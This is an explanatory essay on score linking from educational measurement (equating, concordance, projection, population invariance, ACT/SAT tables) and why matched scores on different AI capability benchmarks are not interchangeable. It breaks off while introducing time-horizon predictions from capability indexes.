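# Mistaking weakly linked test scores for interchangeable scores in claims about AI capability

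## What it takes for two test scores to be interchangeable

In educational measurement, linking is any procedure that relates scores on one test to scores on another. Examiners have needed it for more than a century to compare students who sat different tests. Readers of AI reports now need it too. Suppose two developers each publish a safety report on a new AI model. Developer A reports that its model solved 70% of the company's cyber suite, which tests whether a model can break into computer systems. Developer B reports 70% on its own suite. A reader compares the reports and concludes that the models are equally good at hacking.

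The conclusion may be true, but the two numbers are almost no evidence for it. Suppose A's suite has 40 puzzles, each a deliberately weakened program with a line of text hidden inside, and the model gets one attempt at each. B's suite has 200 known flaws in real software, and the model gets ten attempts at each. Two models with equal percentages on these suites could differ greatly in skill, in either direction, or not at all.

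A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with fixed scoring, used to compare AI models. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would cause serious harm in the wrong hands, such as attacking a power grid or helping to make a biological weapon. Its result can help show whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or regulator requires further safeguards or limits. The test taker is the AI model plus any tools and software the testers give it. The theory of linking was developed through testing schoolchildren, college applicants and army recruits, and the evidence for it comes from them. But its definitions require only tests, scores and test takers, so they apply to AI models unchanged.

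### The requirements of equating

Equating is the strongest kind of link. It connects forms of a single test built to the same specification, and Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, describes it as an adjustment for unintended differences in difficulty. An admissions test, for instance, needs new questions for every sitting. If the spring questions are slightly harder than the autumn ones, equating raises the spring scores to compensate. The scores are then interchangeable, meaning it makes no difference to any applicant or admissions decision which form the applicant took.

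That is a demanding goal, and the tests have to meet demanding conditions before anyone can claim it. Holland, in *A Framework and History for Score Linking*, lists five, which he and his colleague Neil Dorans had set out in 2000:

1. Same construct. Both tests measure the same underlying skill or trait. Otherwise the conversion turns a mark for one skill into a mark for a different skill.
2. Equal reliability. A test taker's score would wander about as much from one sitting to the next on either test. Otherwise a converted score looks more precise, or less precise, than it is.
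3. Symmetry. Converting a score from X to Y and back again returns the original score. Otherwise the answer depends on which test one started from.
4. Equity. No test taker has a reason to prefer one test to the other. Otherwise people gain or lose by the choice of test.
5. Population invariance. The conversion comes out the same whichever group of test takers supplies the data. Otherwise a conversion worked out on one group misplaces the members of another.

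Scores from the two cyber suites are not interchangeable. Finding a planted line of text and exploiting a flaw in real software are overlapping but different skills. The suites also differ in precision. If the tasks are treated as a random sample from a larger pool, a score of 70% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points on 40 tasks and about 3 on 200 tasks.

Symmetry requires that converting a score from test X to test Y and back gives the original score. This rules out the method that most people would try first, which is to fit a regression line to the scores of test takers who took both tests. Suppose each test has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Regression predicts a score of 66 on Y for someone with 70 on X, because the predicted score is only 0.8 times as far from the average as the known score. For someone with 66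 on Y, it predicts 62.8 on X instead of 70. Regression is a good way to predict a score (always with some error), but it cannot make two scores interchangeable.

Equity is the hardest of the five requirements to grasp in the abstract, but an example helps. The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) retells examiners' lore that a candidate who expects to do badly, and can choose between forms, should take the less reliable one. Suppose the pass mark is 70 and the candidate's true level is 60. The candidate passes about once in 160 attempts on a form whose errors have a standard deviation of 4 points, and about once in six if the standard deviation is 10 points. The candidate's average score is 60 on both forms, so matching the averages doesn't remove the reason to prefer the less reliable one. In a dangerous capability evaluation, a developer may instead want a low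 score. If its model's true level is 80 and it wants a score under a threshold of 70, it has the same one-in-six chance on the less reliable test and very little chance on the more reliable one.

Noise is only one reason to prefer a test. The Council also describes a Californian plan to let each school district choose from a list of statistically linked commercial tests and to rate schools on the results. High scores could earn a school money. Many people feared that districts would pick the test closest to their own curriculum, and many experts doubted that the tests could be linked well enough. California dropped the plan and chose a single test for the whole state. AI developers who write or select their own test suites can likewise choose tests that favor their models, whether or not they do.

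Moses gives six requirements instead of five, adding that testers must give both tests under the same conditions, including instructions, timing, scoring procedures and permitted aids. Holland had included this in the requirements on construct and reliability, so the two lists differ mostly in organization, but listing it separately is useful for AI. A model with ten attempts at each task and a model with one attempt have not taken the same test, even if the tasks are identical. Small changes in conditions can also add up unexpectedly. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the federal survey of what American schoolchildren know, changed several details of its reading assessment in 1984, and its 1986 results then showed large losses among 9- and 17-year-olds. According to the National Research Council, later studies found a number of very small effects, none of which could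 have produced the drop alone.

No pair of real tests meets all the requirements perfectly. Moses calls them aspirational and records that critics have found them vague, impractical or impossible to satisfy. John Flanagan wrote in 1951 that comparability for every kind of group was logically impossible, even between forms of one test, but William Angoff insisted twenty years later that a conversion should not depend on whose data went into it. In practice, the people who run testing programmes treat equating as something they can come close enough to. They build the forms alike from the start and use statistics only to adjust for the differences that remain.

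### Where the comparison with temperature breaks down

Scores on two tests usually can't be converted as exactly as Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures, the comparison the National Research Council uses to introduce linking. A visitor who reads that Paris is having a 35-degree heat wave can multiply by nine fifths and add 32 to get 95 degrees Fahrenheit. That formula is exact, stays the same over time and across substances, and doesn't have to be estimated from a sample of temperatures.

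A link between tests is always an estimate. Even if two tests matched perfectly in content and format, the conversion between their scores would have a margin of error because it would be based on a finite group of test takers. The committee's interim report, the National Academies' *Coming to Terms*, calls temperature "only a partial analogy" and distinguishes two problems with links, inaccuracy and inconsistency. Inaccuracy is like the margin of error in an opinion poll and shrinks as more test takers supply data. Inconsistency means that the link differs from one kind of test taker to another. It comes from the tests themselves and from what the test takers have learned, so a larger sample helps measure it but doesn't reduce it.

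The Anchor Test Study of the early 1970s linked eight commercial reading tests using 21 samples of about 5,000 students each, a scale nobody in AI can match. The relationships between the tests still differed between racial groups. Someone linking two suites of cybersecurity tests might have only a few dozen AI models to work with, many of them close relatives from the same few companies. More models would make the link more accurate, but the link is quite possibly also inconsistent across groups of models, and more models would not fix that.

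### The ladder of links

Most pairs of tests don't meet the requirements for equating, but people link them anyway, often for good reasons. Measurement specialists have therefore classified the weaker links by what the tests and the test takers have in common. The classification below takes its definitions mainly from the National Research Council and adds concordance from Holland.

| Link | What is alike | What differs | How to read "x on one test matches y on the other" |
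|---|---|---|---|
| Equating | Construct, specification, reliability, conditions | Difficulty, slightly and by accident | Either score can replace the other for any purpose |
| Calibration | Construct | Reliability, usually because one test is shorter | The scores mark the same level, but each keeps its own margin of error |
| Concordance | Broad subject, typical use, the group of test takers | Specification, and to some extent construct | The scores hold the same rank in the group that took both tests |
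| Projection | The group of test takers | Possibly everything about the tests | Test takers with x score y on average, and the match does not run backwards |
| Statistical moderation | Some common measure, or an assumed reference group | The tests and the groups who took them | The scores stand equally high, relative to a reference group |
| Social moderation | The standard that a panel has in mind | The tests and the groups who took them | A panel judged that the two performances meet the same standard |

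A publisher does calibration, in the table's sense, when it makes a short screening version of a long test and reports the short version's scores on the long test's scale. AI testers do something similar when they run a small subset of a large benchmark and report the result as if it were a score on the whole benchmark. The practice is sound within limits, but Holland points out that putting a short test on a long test's scale cannot make the short test more reliable. The Council warns that some users will ignore the short test's larger margin of error once the scores look alike.

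Statistical moderation handles a harder case, in which different people took different tests. Holland's example is the set of subject tests that American college applicants took alongside the SAT, the general admissions test. The applicants who took French were not the ones who took chemistry, so raw results in the two subjects are a poor guide to who did better. But all of them had taken the SAT, so its verbal and mathematical scores could serve as an anchor, the common measure used to link the tests. The procedure estimates the distribution of scores that a single reference population with known SAT results would have had in each subject, then lines up the two distributions. Equal scores in French and chemistry then indicate roughly equal standing, but not that the French candidate could have passed chemistry. The result also depends heavily on how closely the anchor is related to each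 subject, and on assumptions about the anchor that are hard to check because nobody has seen the reference population take either test. An AI counterpart would line up one laboratory's cyber suite with another laboratory's biology suite through a general benchmark that both laboratories' models had taken.

Holland works through which of the five requirements each weaker link breaks. Calibrating a short form to a long one breaks equal reliability and, as a result, probably equity and population invariance. A concordance only approximately meets the requirement that both tests measure the same construct, and scaling tests of different subjects breaks it by design. Prediction, which includes projection, need not meet any of the five. Adding a test taker's group to the prediction formula breaks population invariance but often improves the forecast.

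Specialists classify the links between tests differently. Linn (1993), in *Linking Results of Distinct Assessments*, lists five types, using "prediction" for what the Council calls projection and giving concordance no separate entry. The Council also drew on the work of Mislevy, who in *Linking Educational Assessments* (1992) was equally concerned to discourage the belief that statistical methods can make all tests comparable. Holland and Dorans (2006) grouped links into three families, called predicting, scale aligning and equating. They treat calibration and concordance as kinds of scale aligning, and call statistical moderation anchor scaling. They leave out a panel's judgment because they define a link as a transformation of scores.

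Moses keeps most of the 2006 scheme but avoids the word "calibration". Some authors use it for linking tests meant for different school grades, and others for fitting the models of item response theory, which estimate test-taker ability and task difficulty together on one scale. The word is even more confusing in AI, where it commonly refers to how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A reader who is told that two benchmarks "were calibrated" therefore learns very little about which claims the scores can support. These disputes over names matter less than they might seem to, because everyone in this literature considers equating the strongest kind of link, and for the same reason.

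### Why the computation does not settle the strength of a link

An equating usually cannot be told from a concordance by how it was computed, because the standard method for both is the equipercentile function. The statistician gives both tests to the same group of test takers, or to two matching groups. For each score x on the first test, the statistician finds F(x), the proportion of the group that scored x or lower, and links x to the score y on the second test for which the corresponding proportion, G(y), equals F(x). In an example from the National Academies, 75% of the group score 122 or less on test X and 75% score 257 or less on test Y, so 122 is linked to 257.

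A simpler version matches only the averages and standard deviations:

y = (mean of Y) + (standard deviation of Y ÷ standard deviation of X) × (x − mean of X)

Both methods are symmetric, which regression is not, but they are easy to misread because neither includes the correlation between the two tests. The equipercentile method will produce a smooth, official-looking conversion table for two forms of one exam, and also for a cyber suite and a French exam if the same test takers sat both. Holland notes that the same function is used for equating, concordance, calibration and the scaling of unrelated subjects, and that the converted scores are interchangeable only when the choice of group of test takers makes little or no difference to the result.

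During the First World War, the United States Army used both strong and weak links between test scores. Its Alpha test, for recruits who could read and write English, came in five forms, and the makers had assigned questions to the forms at random. The forms came out nearly equal, except that Form B was somewhat harder, and the army seems to have treated the scores as interchangeable without adjustment. The Beta test, for recruits who could not read and write English, had quite different questions and a different format. Army statisticians gave both tests to a special sample of men and put the results on one seven-point scale of letter grades, so a recruit's file could show a C+ from either test. An Alpha C+ and a Beta C+ were not interchangeable despite this proper statistical link, while scores from different Alpha forms were close to interchangeable without one because of how the makers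 had built the forms.

Most of the evidence for a link's strength comes from outside the conversion table: how the makers built the tests, the conditions under which people took them, and whether the table changes when a statistician recomputes it on a different group.

### The form of the error

The mistake of the reader with two safety reports has a general form, which applies to every rung of the ladder below equating:

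1. A link between tests X and Y supports inference A.
2. Inference B would require X and Y to be equated.
3. The reader draws inference B.

This is over-reading, and it can happen even when the link is good and B is true. The National Academies' committee points out that a link's validity depends on its use, and that a link accurate enough to sort schools or districts may be too inaccurate to classify individual students.

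Researchers in North Carolina gave 2,824 students from 99 schools a short form of the state's mathematics test together with some questions from NAEP, and used the results to project state scores onto the NAEP scale. The link predicted the state's NAEP averages with only modest error, so it was safe to use for inference A, about how North Carolina as a whole would have done on NAEP. But it needed separate adjustments of between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups. The National Research Council concluded that it was unsuitable for inference B, about what an individual student would have scored, so a parent could not rely on it to convert a child's state score into a NAEP score.

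In the cyber example, the reader had only two percentages and no link between them. Suppose someone runs thirty AI models on both suites and finds that 70% on A's suite holds the same rank among them as 55% on B's. This concordance supports only a claim about rank among these thirty models. Now suppose Developer B has set a capability threshold at 60% on its own suite, and someone argues that A's model, with its 70%, would have scored 55% there and therefore needs no further safeguards. The argument treats 55% as a score the model earned on B's suite. That would require equating the two suites, which matching ranks across thirty models does not do.

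## Concordance: matching scores by rank in one group

Statisticians usually use the equipercentile method to match scores by rank in a concordance. In an invented example, twenty students take both test X, scored from 1 to 5, and test Y, scored from 10 to 80 in steps of 10.

1. Count the students at each score. On X, from 1 up to 5, there are 2, 4, 8, 4 and 2 students. On Y, from 10 up to 80, there are 1, 1, 4, 4, 2, 4, 2 and 2.
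2. For each score, find the percentage of the group who scored that much or less. On X, 6 of the 20 students scored 2 or less, which is 30%.
3. Match each X score to the Y score with the same percentage. On Y, 30% of the students scored 30 or less, so 2 on X matches 30 on Y.
4. Where no Y score has the same percentage, interpolate between the two nearest.

| Percentage of the group at or below | Score on X | Score on Y |
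|---|---|---|
| 5 | | 10 |
| 10 | 1 | 20 |
| 30 | 2 | 30 |
| 50 | | 40 |
| 60 | | 50 |
| 70 | 3 | 55 (interpolated) |
| 80 | | 60 |
| 90 | 4 | 70 |
| 100 | 5 | 80 |

A score of 3 on X needs the interpolation. Seventy percent of the students scored 3 or less, and the nearest percentages on Y are 60% (at a score of 50) and 80% (at 60), so the match is 55, a score that nobody can get. Hanson, Harris and colleagues (2001), in *Suggestions for the Evaluation and Use of Concordance Results*, point out that when tests have only whole-number scores, there is more than one way to fill the gaps, so there is no unique equipercentile table. A common alternative, which counts only half of the students who share a score, moves the match for 3 from 55 to about 47. The choice of method matters much less on a test with many possible scores.

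One step on X corresponds to anywhere from 10 to 25 points on Y, depending on where it falls, so converting an average can give the wrong result. If two students score 2 and 4 on X, their average of 3 converts to 55 on Y, but their individual scores convert to 30 and 70, which average 50. The College Board, which owns the SAT, tells users of its tables not to convert means, medians or ranges.

The method ignores the correlation between the tests, so shuffling the Y scores at random among the twenty students would not change the table.

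### The ACT and the SAT

American colleges accept two admissions tests, the ACT (scored from 1 to 36) and the SAT (scored from 400 to 1600). A college that sets a minimum SAT score for a scholarship needs a way to judge applicants who took only the ACT, and the obvious one is a table of matching scores. Some early proposals for such tables also aimed to reduce testing in schools, since a student with one score would not need to take the other exam.

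William Angoff and E. F. Lindquist, two of the best-known measurement specialists of the time, argued against such tables. Angoff worked for the Educational Testing Service, which built the SAT, and Lindquist had helped found the company behind the ACT. According to Moses, Angoff (1962), in *Can Useful General-Purpose Equivalency Tables be Prepared for Different College Admissions Tests?*, and Lindquist two years later objected to flaws in the proposals and to the ways people might misuse the results. Hanson and colleagues, who worked at ACT, cite both men for the now widely accepted technical point that no conversion is likely to make an individual's scores interchangeable when two tests measure different things.

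Colleges still had to compare applicants, and statisticians have produced several ACT/SAT concordances since. *Correspondences Between ACT and SAT I Scores* (Dorans, 1999) provides concordances for only some scores. Dorans built one for the two mathematics sections because they covered much the same material. The SAT's verbal section had no single ACT counterpart. About half of it was critical reading, which resembled the ACT's reading section, while the ACT's English section was closer to a writing test. He therefore matched the verbal score to the sum of the ACT English and reading scores. For ACT science reasoning, he offered only predictions, not a concordance.

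Dorans also discussed a concordance for the overall totals, which correlated at 0.92. The concordance matched an ACT sum of 125 to an SAT total of 1400, but he did not regard the two scores as interchangeable.

The College Board redesigned the SAT in 2016 and published new concordance tables soon after. Roorda (2016), ACT's chief executive at the time, objected that they relied on students from the March sitting alone. He wrote that the tables for the 2006 revision came out only after more than a year of data had been collected. Spring test takers are less likely than autumn ones to be in their final year, and students willing to take the first edition of a redesigned test are probably atypical. Roorda was defending a rival product, but his objection was sound in principle, because a concordance depends on whose scores go into it.

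The two organisations then spent nine months on a joint study and replaced the 2016 tables. According to ACT (2018), the linking group was nearly 600,000 members of the high school class of 2017 who had taken both tests. Moses describes the usual preparation before percentiles are matched. Statisticians choose which score to use for students who took a test more than once, and drop students who took the ACT and SAT far apart. For the 2018 tables, they also weighted the data to account for the order in which students took the tests, and to make the group more like each test's full population, which includes students who never took the other test. The published table matches an ACT score of 28 to an SAT score of 1310, with a range of 1300 to 1320 because the SAT scale has finer steps (ACT, 2018).

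### Why the table depends on the group

The match between ACT and SAT totals differs for men and women and across racial and ethnic groups. Moses attributes this largely to the different weight each total gives mathematics. Mathematics was one of the four sections summed for the ACT total in the earlier studies, so it made up 25% of that total, but it made up 50% of the SAT total, which was the sum of a verbal and a mathematics score.

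If two groups of students have the same ACT totals, but one is stronger in mathematics and weaker in everything else, that group will have higher SAT totals, because the SAT gives mathematics twice the weight that the ACT does. A table built on that group will therefore match any given ACT score to a higher SAT score than a table built on the other group, though each table is correct for its own group.

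Publishers issue a single table anyway. Separate tables would give two applicants with the same ACT score different SAT equivalents because of their sex or ethnicity, and few colleges would want to explain that to them. But it is possible to measure how much the single table conceals. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, introduced a measure called the root mean square difference, or RMSD, for this purpose. In slightly simplified notation, the formula given in von Davier and Liu (2006), in *Population Invariance of Test Equating and Linking*, is:

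RMSD(x) = √( Σ wⱼ × [eⱼ(x) − e(x)]² ) ÷ σ

- x is a score on test X.
- e(x) is the Y score that matches x in the table built on the whole group.
- eⱼ(x) is the Y score that matches x in a table built only on subgroup j, for instance women.
- wⱼ is the weight of subgroup j. It can be the subgroup's share of the whole group, or the same for every subgroup, and the weights add up to 1.
- Σ means that one adds up the terms for all the subgroups.
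- σ is the standard deviation of Y scores in the whole group.

An RMSD of 0 means every subgroup's table agrees with the overall table at that score. An RMSD of 0.1 means the subgroup tables typically differ from the overall table by a tenth of a standard deviation. A related measure, REMSD, summarises the whole table in one number by averaging the squared gaps over everyone's X scores and then taking the square root.

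The measure is easiest to understand when all the tables are straight lines with the same slope. Dorans and Holland showed that it then depends only on how far each subgroup's average lies from the overall average on the two tests, in standard deviations. In symbols, the gap between a subgroup's table and the overall table, divided by σ, is the same at every score:

gap ÷ σ = (subgroup's distance from the average on Y) − (subgroup's distance from the average on X)

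If women average a quarter of a standard deviation above the whole group on both tests, their concordance table matches the whole group's. If they average a quarter of a standard deviation above the whole group on Y but match it on X, their table differs from the whole group's by that amount. So groups can differ greatly in ability and still share a concordance, provided they differ by the same amount on both tests.

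Because RMSD is an average, it can hide a large error for a small subgroup. Suppose a subgroup makes up 5% of test takers and its table differs from the overall one by 40 points. If the other subgroups' tables closely match the overall one, the numerator of the formula is only about 9 points. Moses reports that for this reason Michael Kolen and Robert Brennan, who wrote a standard textbook on equating, proposed comparing pairs of subgroup tables directly. He also gives a traditional rule of thumb for equating, that a gap starts to matter when it exceeds half a reporting unit. On the SAT, which reports scores in tens, that would be 5 points.

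### Two invented cyber suites

The same problem can arise with AI benchmarks. The suites, models and scores in this example are invented. Suites A and B both test reconnaissance (finding out what machines and software a target runs) and exploit development (writing code that uses a flaw to break in). Suite A gives reconnaissance 75% of the marks and exploit development 25%, while Suite B weights them equally.

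| Model | Reconnaissance | Exploit development | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 80 | 40 | 70 | 60 |
| N | 60 | 100 | 70 | 80 |

The models tie on A and are 20 points apart on B. Which B score should the table give for 70 on A?

That depends on the other models in the linking group. Suppose M belongs to a family of models that all score 40 points higher on reconnaissance than on exploit development. Every member scores exactly 10 points lower on B than on A, so a table built on this family matches 70 on A to 60 on B. Suppose N's family has the opposite profile, with exploit development always 40 points higher. Its members all score 10 points higher on B than on A, so their table matches 70 to 80. The two suites correlate perfectly within each family, so someone who built a table on one family and checked it on the same family would find no errors.

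Pooling the families doesn't solve the problem. Take five models from each, with scores on A of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 in both families. Eight of the ten models score 60 or less on A, and eight score 60 or less on B, so the pooled table matches 60 to 60. But the two models that scored 60 on A actually scored 50 and 70 on B. The pooled match is wrong for both of them. The standard deviation of the B scores is about 17.3, so:

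RMSD(60) = √( ½ × (50 − 60)² + ½ × (70 − 60)² ) ÷ 17.3 ≈ 0.58

An error of more than half a standard deviation is large enough to change how a reader ranks most of these models.

Even a correct match would not show how models differ in particular skills. M and N have the same score on A, but N's score for writing exploits is two and a half times M's. A reader who mainly wants to know whether a model can write new exploits needs the subscores, which can't be worked out from a total on A or its match on B.

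### What a match supports

The College Board tells colleges to read matched scores as having the same rank among students who took both tests at about the same time. It adds that a matched score isn't a perfect prediction of how a student would do on the other test. ACT's *Official Concordance Tables* states that its tables "do not equate scores" or predict performance on the other test. Yet the 2018 announcement lists converting scores for use in a predictive model among the intended uses, which means using a matched score in place of a real one.

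Hanson and colleagues would allow such a use only if data from people who took both tests show that the matched score and the real one lead to much the same conclusion. They would also want separate evidence for each kind of conclusion. In one check, they compared cutoffs on ACT mathematics and the numerical skills test from ASSET, a set of tests that colleges used to place students in courses. A 42 on the ASSET test matched an 18 on the ACT. Among students who took both, 78% fell on the same side of the two cutoffs. For the other 22%, the decision would have depended on which test counted, even though the cutoffs had about the same rank. They add that the agreement may be overstated, because researchers typically compute such rates from the same students they used to build the table.

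To limit the damage, they suggest relying on the concordance only where a moderate error would not change the result. Suppose a college requires 42 on ASSET's writing test for its standard English course, and that score matches a range of 16 to 18 on ACT English. The college can place students with 15 or less in the remedial course and students with 19 or more in the standard one. Only those in between have to take ASSET.

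Measuring change was harder. Hanson and colleagues used the records of 84,260 students who took the ACT in both April and October 1998 to test what would happen if a student's second reading score were missing and had to be estimated from the science reasoning score. Scores on the two sections have a correlation of 0.75. The researchers built a concordance using 1,500 of the students and tested it on another 1,500. Students whose actual reading score had not changed appeared to have gained or lost as much as 10 points on a 36-point scale. Measurement error in the two reading scores would typically have produced a difference of about 3.5 points. People make a similar calculation when they test an old AI model on one benchmark and its successor on another, then convert the second score to estimate the rate of progress.

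Concordances are safer for describing whole groups, because errors for individual students can largely cancel out in a distribution. When ACT overhauled its test in 1989, some members of the class of 1990 had taken only the old version. To include them in its national norms, which show how a score compares with those of other students, ACT converted the distribution of their old scores using a concordance built on a nationally representative sample. Hanson and colleagues consider this kind of use less problematic, as long as the group resembles the sample used to build the concordance.

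A sound concordance between two cyber test suites, A and B, would support a claim such as "scores of 70 on A and 60 on B each placed a model ahead of about three quarters of the models in this group, tested with these tools". It would not show that two models with matching scores have the same skills, or that the match will hold for model families outside the group.

### AI models as a linking group

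AI models are hard to use as a linking group, partly because there are so few of them. In a group of thirty models, each accounts for more than 3% of the ranking, so a single unusual result can shift a match by several points. The effect is worst at the top of the ranking. If the highest score on A is 85 and the highest on B is 75, the table matches 85 to 75 based on only two results, which may come from different models.

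Many models are also closely related and probably share strengths and weaknesses. If twelve of the thirty come from one developer, the table will be skewed towards that developer's profile, as it would have been towards M's family in the invented example. Giving each family equal weight when computing RMSD keeps the largest family from dominating the result. But a family of three models is too small to give a reliable table of its own, so the check is least reliable for small families, which need it most.

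The ACT and SAT statisticians could adjust their linking group because they knew who took each test, but nobody has a comparable list for AI models. Developers decide which models to release, and outside testers can usually reach only those. Developers also decide which of their own results to publish. Both choices shape any group assembled from published results, so it is hard to say what larger population the group represents.

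Testing conditions vary more for models than for students. One team may test a model in January on suite A with a single attempt per task. Another may test it in June on suite B with ten attempts, a larger computing budget and better hacking tools. If every model were tested in both of these ways, the resulting table could be used only to compare A scores under the January conditions with B scores under the June conditions. If only some models had the better tools, their ranks partly reflect the testers' effort, and the table has no clear meaning.

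When hardly any models have taken both suites, the statistician has to link two different groups through a third test. Examination boards face the same difficulty, though with far more data. In *Which assessment is harder?*, Benton and Williamson (2022) tested five standard methods of linking groups through other exams the candidates had taken. They used eight pairs of school examinations that were identical except for the cover sheet, with a separate group of at least 3,000 candidates taking each exam, so a correct link would match every score to itself. Even under apparently favourable conditions, some of the links were wrong by enough to raise the share of candidates with a grade A by 5 to 10 percent, and no method was consistently the most accurate. Because the exams in each pair were the same, those errors came entirely from differences between the groups and the methods of adjusting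 for them. With two cyber suites, differences in content would be another source of error.

Moses writes that some of the most serious problems with linking have come from computing a table on one group and applying it to another. He recommends checking a link on the populations that will use it, including any that were missing from the original study. This is usually feasible with school exams because next year's students are much like this year's. But the AI population of most interest is the next generation of models, which doesn't exist when the statistician builds the table.

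New models may also score higher than any model in the linking group. If the group's best score on A was 85 and a new model scores 95, no percentile in the data corresponds to the new score. The statistician can extend the top of the table in a straight line, but this assumes that the new model combines reconnaissance and exploit development in roughly the same proportions as the older ones. If its developer has concentrated on exploit development, as with N's family, the extended table will underestimate its score on B. The simplest remedy is to run the new model on suite B.

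## Prediction: estimating a score on a test that was not taken

When nobody can run a model on a second test, or nobody wants to wait for the result, a statistician can estimate the missing score by projection, a one-way statistical prediction. This takes a group of test takers with scores on both tests and a regression line fitted to those scores:

predicted y = (mean of Y) + ρ × (standard deviation of Y ÷ standard deviation of X) × (x − mean of X)

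Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the tests. Without ρ, the formula would be the linear one that matches averages and standard deviations. Multiplying by ρ pulls every prediction towards the group's average, whichever test one predicts from, because a very high score usually comes partly from luck and partly from skills that the other test doesn't measure.

One test can predict scores on another even if the two measure different things. Height, for instance, predicts vocabulary fairly well among children aged 5 to 15, because older children are taller and know more words, but it would predict almost nothing among children of the same age. A projection can therefore be accurate across the group that supplied the data but useless within part of that group.

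Projected scores also vary less than real ones. Suppose X and Y both have an average of 50, a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.8. If scores follow a bell curve, about 230 students in 10,000 will score above 70 on Y. But the projected scores have a standard deviation of 8, so only about 60 of them will be above 70, and a count of high scorers based on the projections would be too low by nearly three quarters.

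A concordance gets that count about right, since it matches the whole distribution, but it makes biased predictions for individuals. In this example it matches 70 on X to 70 on Y, while the students who scored 70 on X average 66 on Y. Its prediction is 4 points too high for them, 4 points too low for students who scored 30, and right on average for those who scored 50. With a correlation of 0.5, the error at 70 would be 10 points. The bias is largest for the highest and lowest scorers, and the newest AI models are usually among the highest.

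### How much uncertainty a link removes

Without a score on X, the best prediction of anyone's Y score is the group's average, and the typical error is one standard deviation of Y. We can compare links by how much they reduce that error.

The calculation is short if both scores are expressed as distances from the average in standard deviations, so that each has a variance of 1. Regression predicts ρx, and the variance of its error, y − ρx, is 1 − ρ². An aligned scale, such as a linear concordance, predicts x itself, and the variance of y − x is 2(1 − ρ). Taking square roots gives the typical errors, and subtracting those from 1 gives the share of uncertainty removed:

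- Regression: 1 − √(1 − ρ²)
- Aligned scale: 1 − √(2(1 − ρ))

Dorans used the first formula to judge whether two tests were close enough for a concordance. Moses (2014), in *Quantifying Error and Uncertainty Reductions in Scaling Functions*, pointed out that this formula gives the error of a regression, not of a concordance, and derived the second formula. The two error variances differ by (1 − ρ)², which is the average squared bias of the aligned scores.

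| Correlation (ρ) | Uncertainty removed by regression | Uncertainty removed by an aligned scale | Typical errors if Y has a standard deviation of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 0% | 8.7 and 10.0 |
| 0.8 | 40% | 37% | 6.0 and 6.3 |
| 0.9 | 56% | 55% | 4.4 and 4.5 |
| 0.95 | 69% | 68% | 3.1 and 3.2 |

The choice of method hardly matters at high correlations but matters a great deal at 0.5, where 2(1 − 0.5) is 1 and the aligned score therefore has the same typical error as the group average. A college that converted applicants' scores with such a table would predict their results no better than if it gave everyone the average. Below 0.5, the table predicts worse than the average does. At a correlation of zero, its typical error is 41% larger, while regression predicts the average for everyone.

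Dorans argued that statisticians should produce a concordance only if a regression between the tests would remove at least half the uncertainty, and should otherwise use projection. The regression removes half the uncertainty when 1 − ρ² equals 0.25, which requires a correlation of 0.866. With the formula for aligned scales, 2(1 − ρ) must equal 0.25, which raises the cut-off slightly to 0.875.

There is no mathematical reason to prefer a 50% threshold to one of 40% or 60%. Brennan, in *Tests in Transition*, calls the threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and warns against drawing firm conclusions from any single benchmark. He was commenting on a redesign of the SAT, in which the new reading and mathematics sections had correlations of 0.912 and 0.922 with the sections they replaced. Those correlations reduce the uncertainty by 59% and 61%, both above the 50% threshold.

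Even with half the uncertainty removed, the typical error is half a standard deviation, so a 95% range extends about one standard deviation either side of the prediction. On a test with a standard deviation of 10, a predicted score of 60 means the real score is probably between 50 and 70.

More precise tests might not help much. Moses examined two linking studies, one in mathematics and one in reading, where the correlations were about 0.8 even though all the scores had reliabilities above 0.9. More than half of the error variance came from differences in what the scores measured. Adding questions to a test reduces the noise in its scores but doesn't remove those differences.

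### Predicting for groups and for individuals

Virginia changed its commercial achievement test in 1997. According to the National Research Council, scores on the old and new eighth-grade mathematics tests had a correlation of 0.81 in a representative sample of 596 students. That is below both cut-offs and barely higher than the correlation of about 0.79 that Brennan reports between the verbal and mathematics sections of the SAT, though the comparison is rough because the students were different. With a correlation of 0.81, regression removes only 41% of the uncertainty about one student's score. Yet when the state used the previous year's results on the old test to predict results on the new one, the predictions were close to the actual results statewide, though the match varied substantially from district to district.

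Statewide predictions can be good even when individual ones are poor, because individual errors largely cancel. With a correlation of 0.8, the typical error for one student is 0.6 standard deviations. If the errors are independent, the typical error for the average of 2,824 students is 0.6 ÷ √2,824, or about 0.01 standard deviations.

The North Carolina study had that many students. Its link predicted the state's averages on the national assessment well but needed adjustments of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups. Such errors don't cancel as the sample grows, because they run in the same direction for everyone in a group. They are roughly ten to twenty times the 0.01 in the example above.

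The statewide averages were accurate because the link reflected North Carolina's own mix of students. Suppose a link overestimates one group's scores by 0.2 standard deviations and is right for everyone else. If the group makes up 20% of students, the state average comes out 0.04 too high, and a statistician can correct it by subtracting 0.04. In a state where the group makes up 70%, the average comes out 0.14 too high, so the same correction leaves it 0.1 too high. A projection that works for one population can therefore fail for another, even if the link's error for each group stays the same.

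Teaching can also make a link out of date. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores improved somewhat more on the state tests than on the national assessment. The National Research Council suggests that once rewards or sanctions depended on state test scores, lessons came to match the state tests more closely, but not the national one. An old link would then predict national scores that were too high. AI developers can likewise make a link out of date by training models to do well on popular benchmarks.

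### Predicting time horizons from capability indexes

AI researchers most often use projection to estimate time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, estimates it by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it has limited capacity, so an estimate can arrive some time after a model's release, and some models never get one. People who want a number sooner predict the time horizon from a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score.

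Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published such a regression. They chose about 60% of the models that had both an index score and a time horizon, fitted a straight line from the index to the logarithm of the time horizon, and checked it on the other 40%. The result was:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

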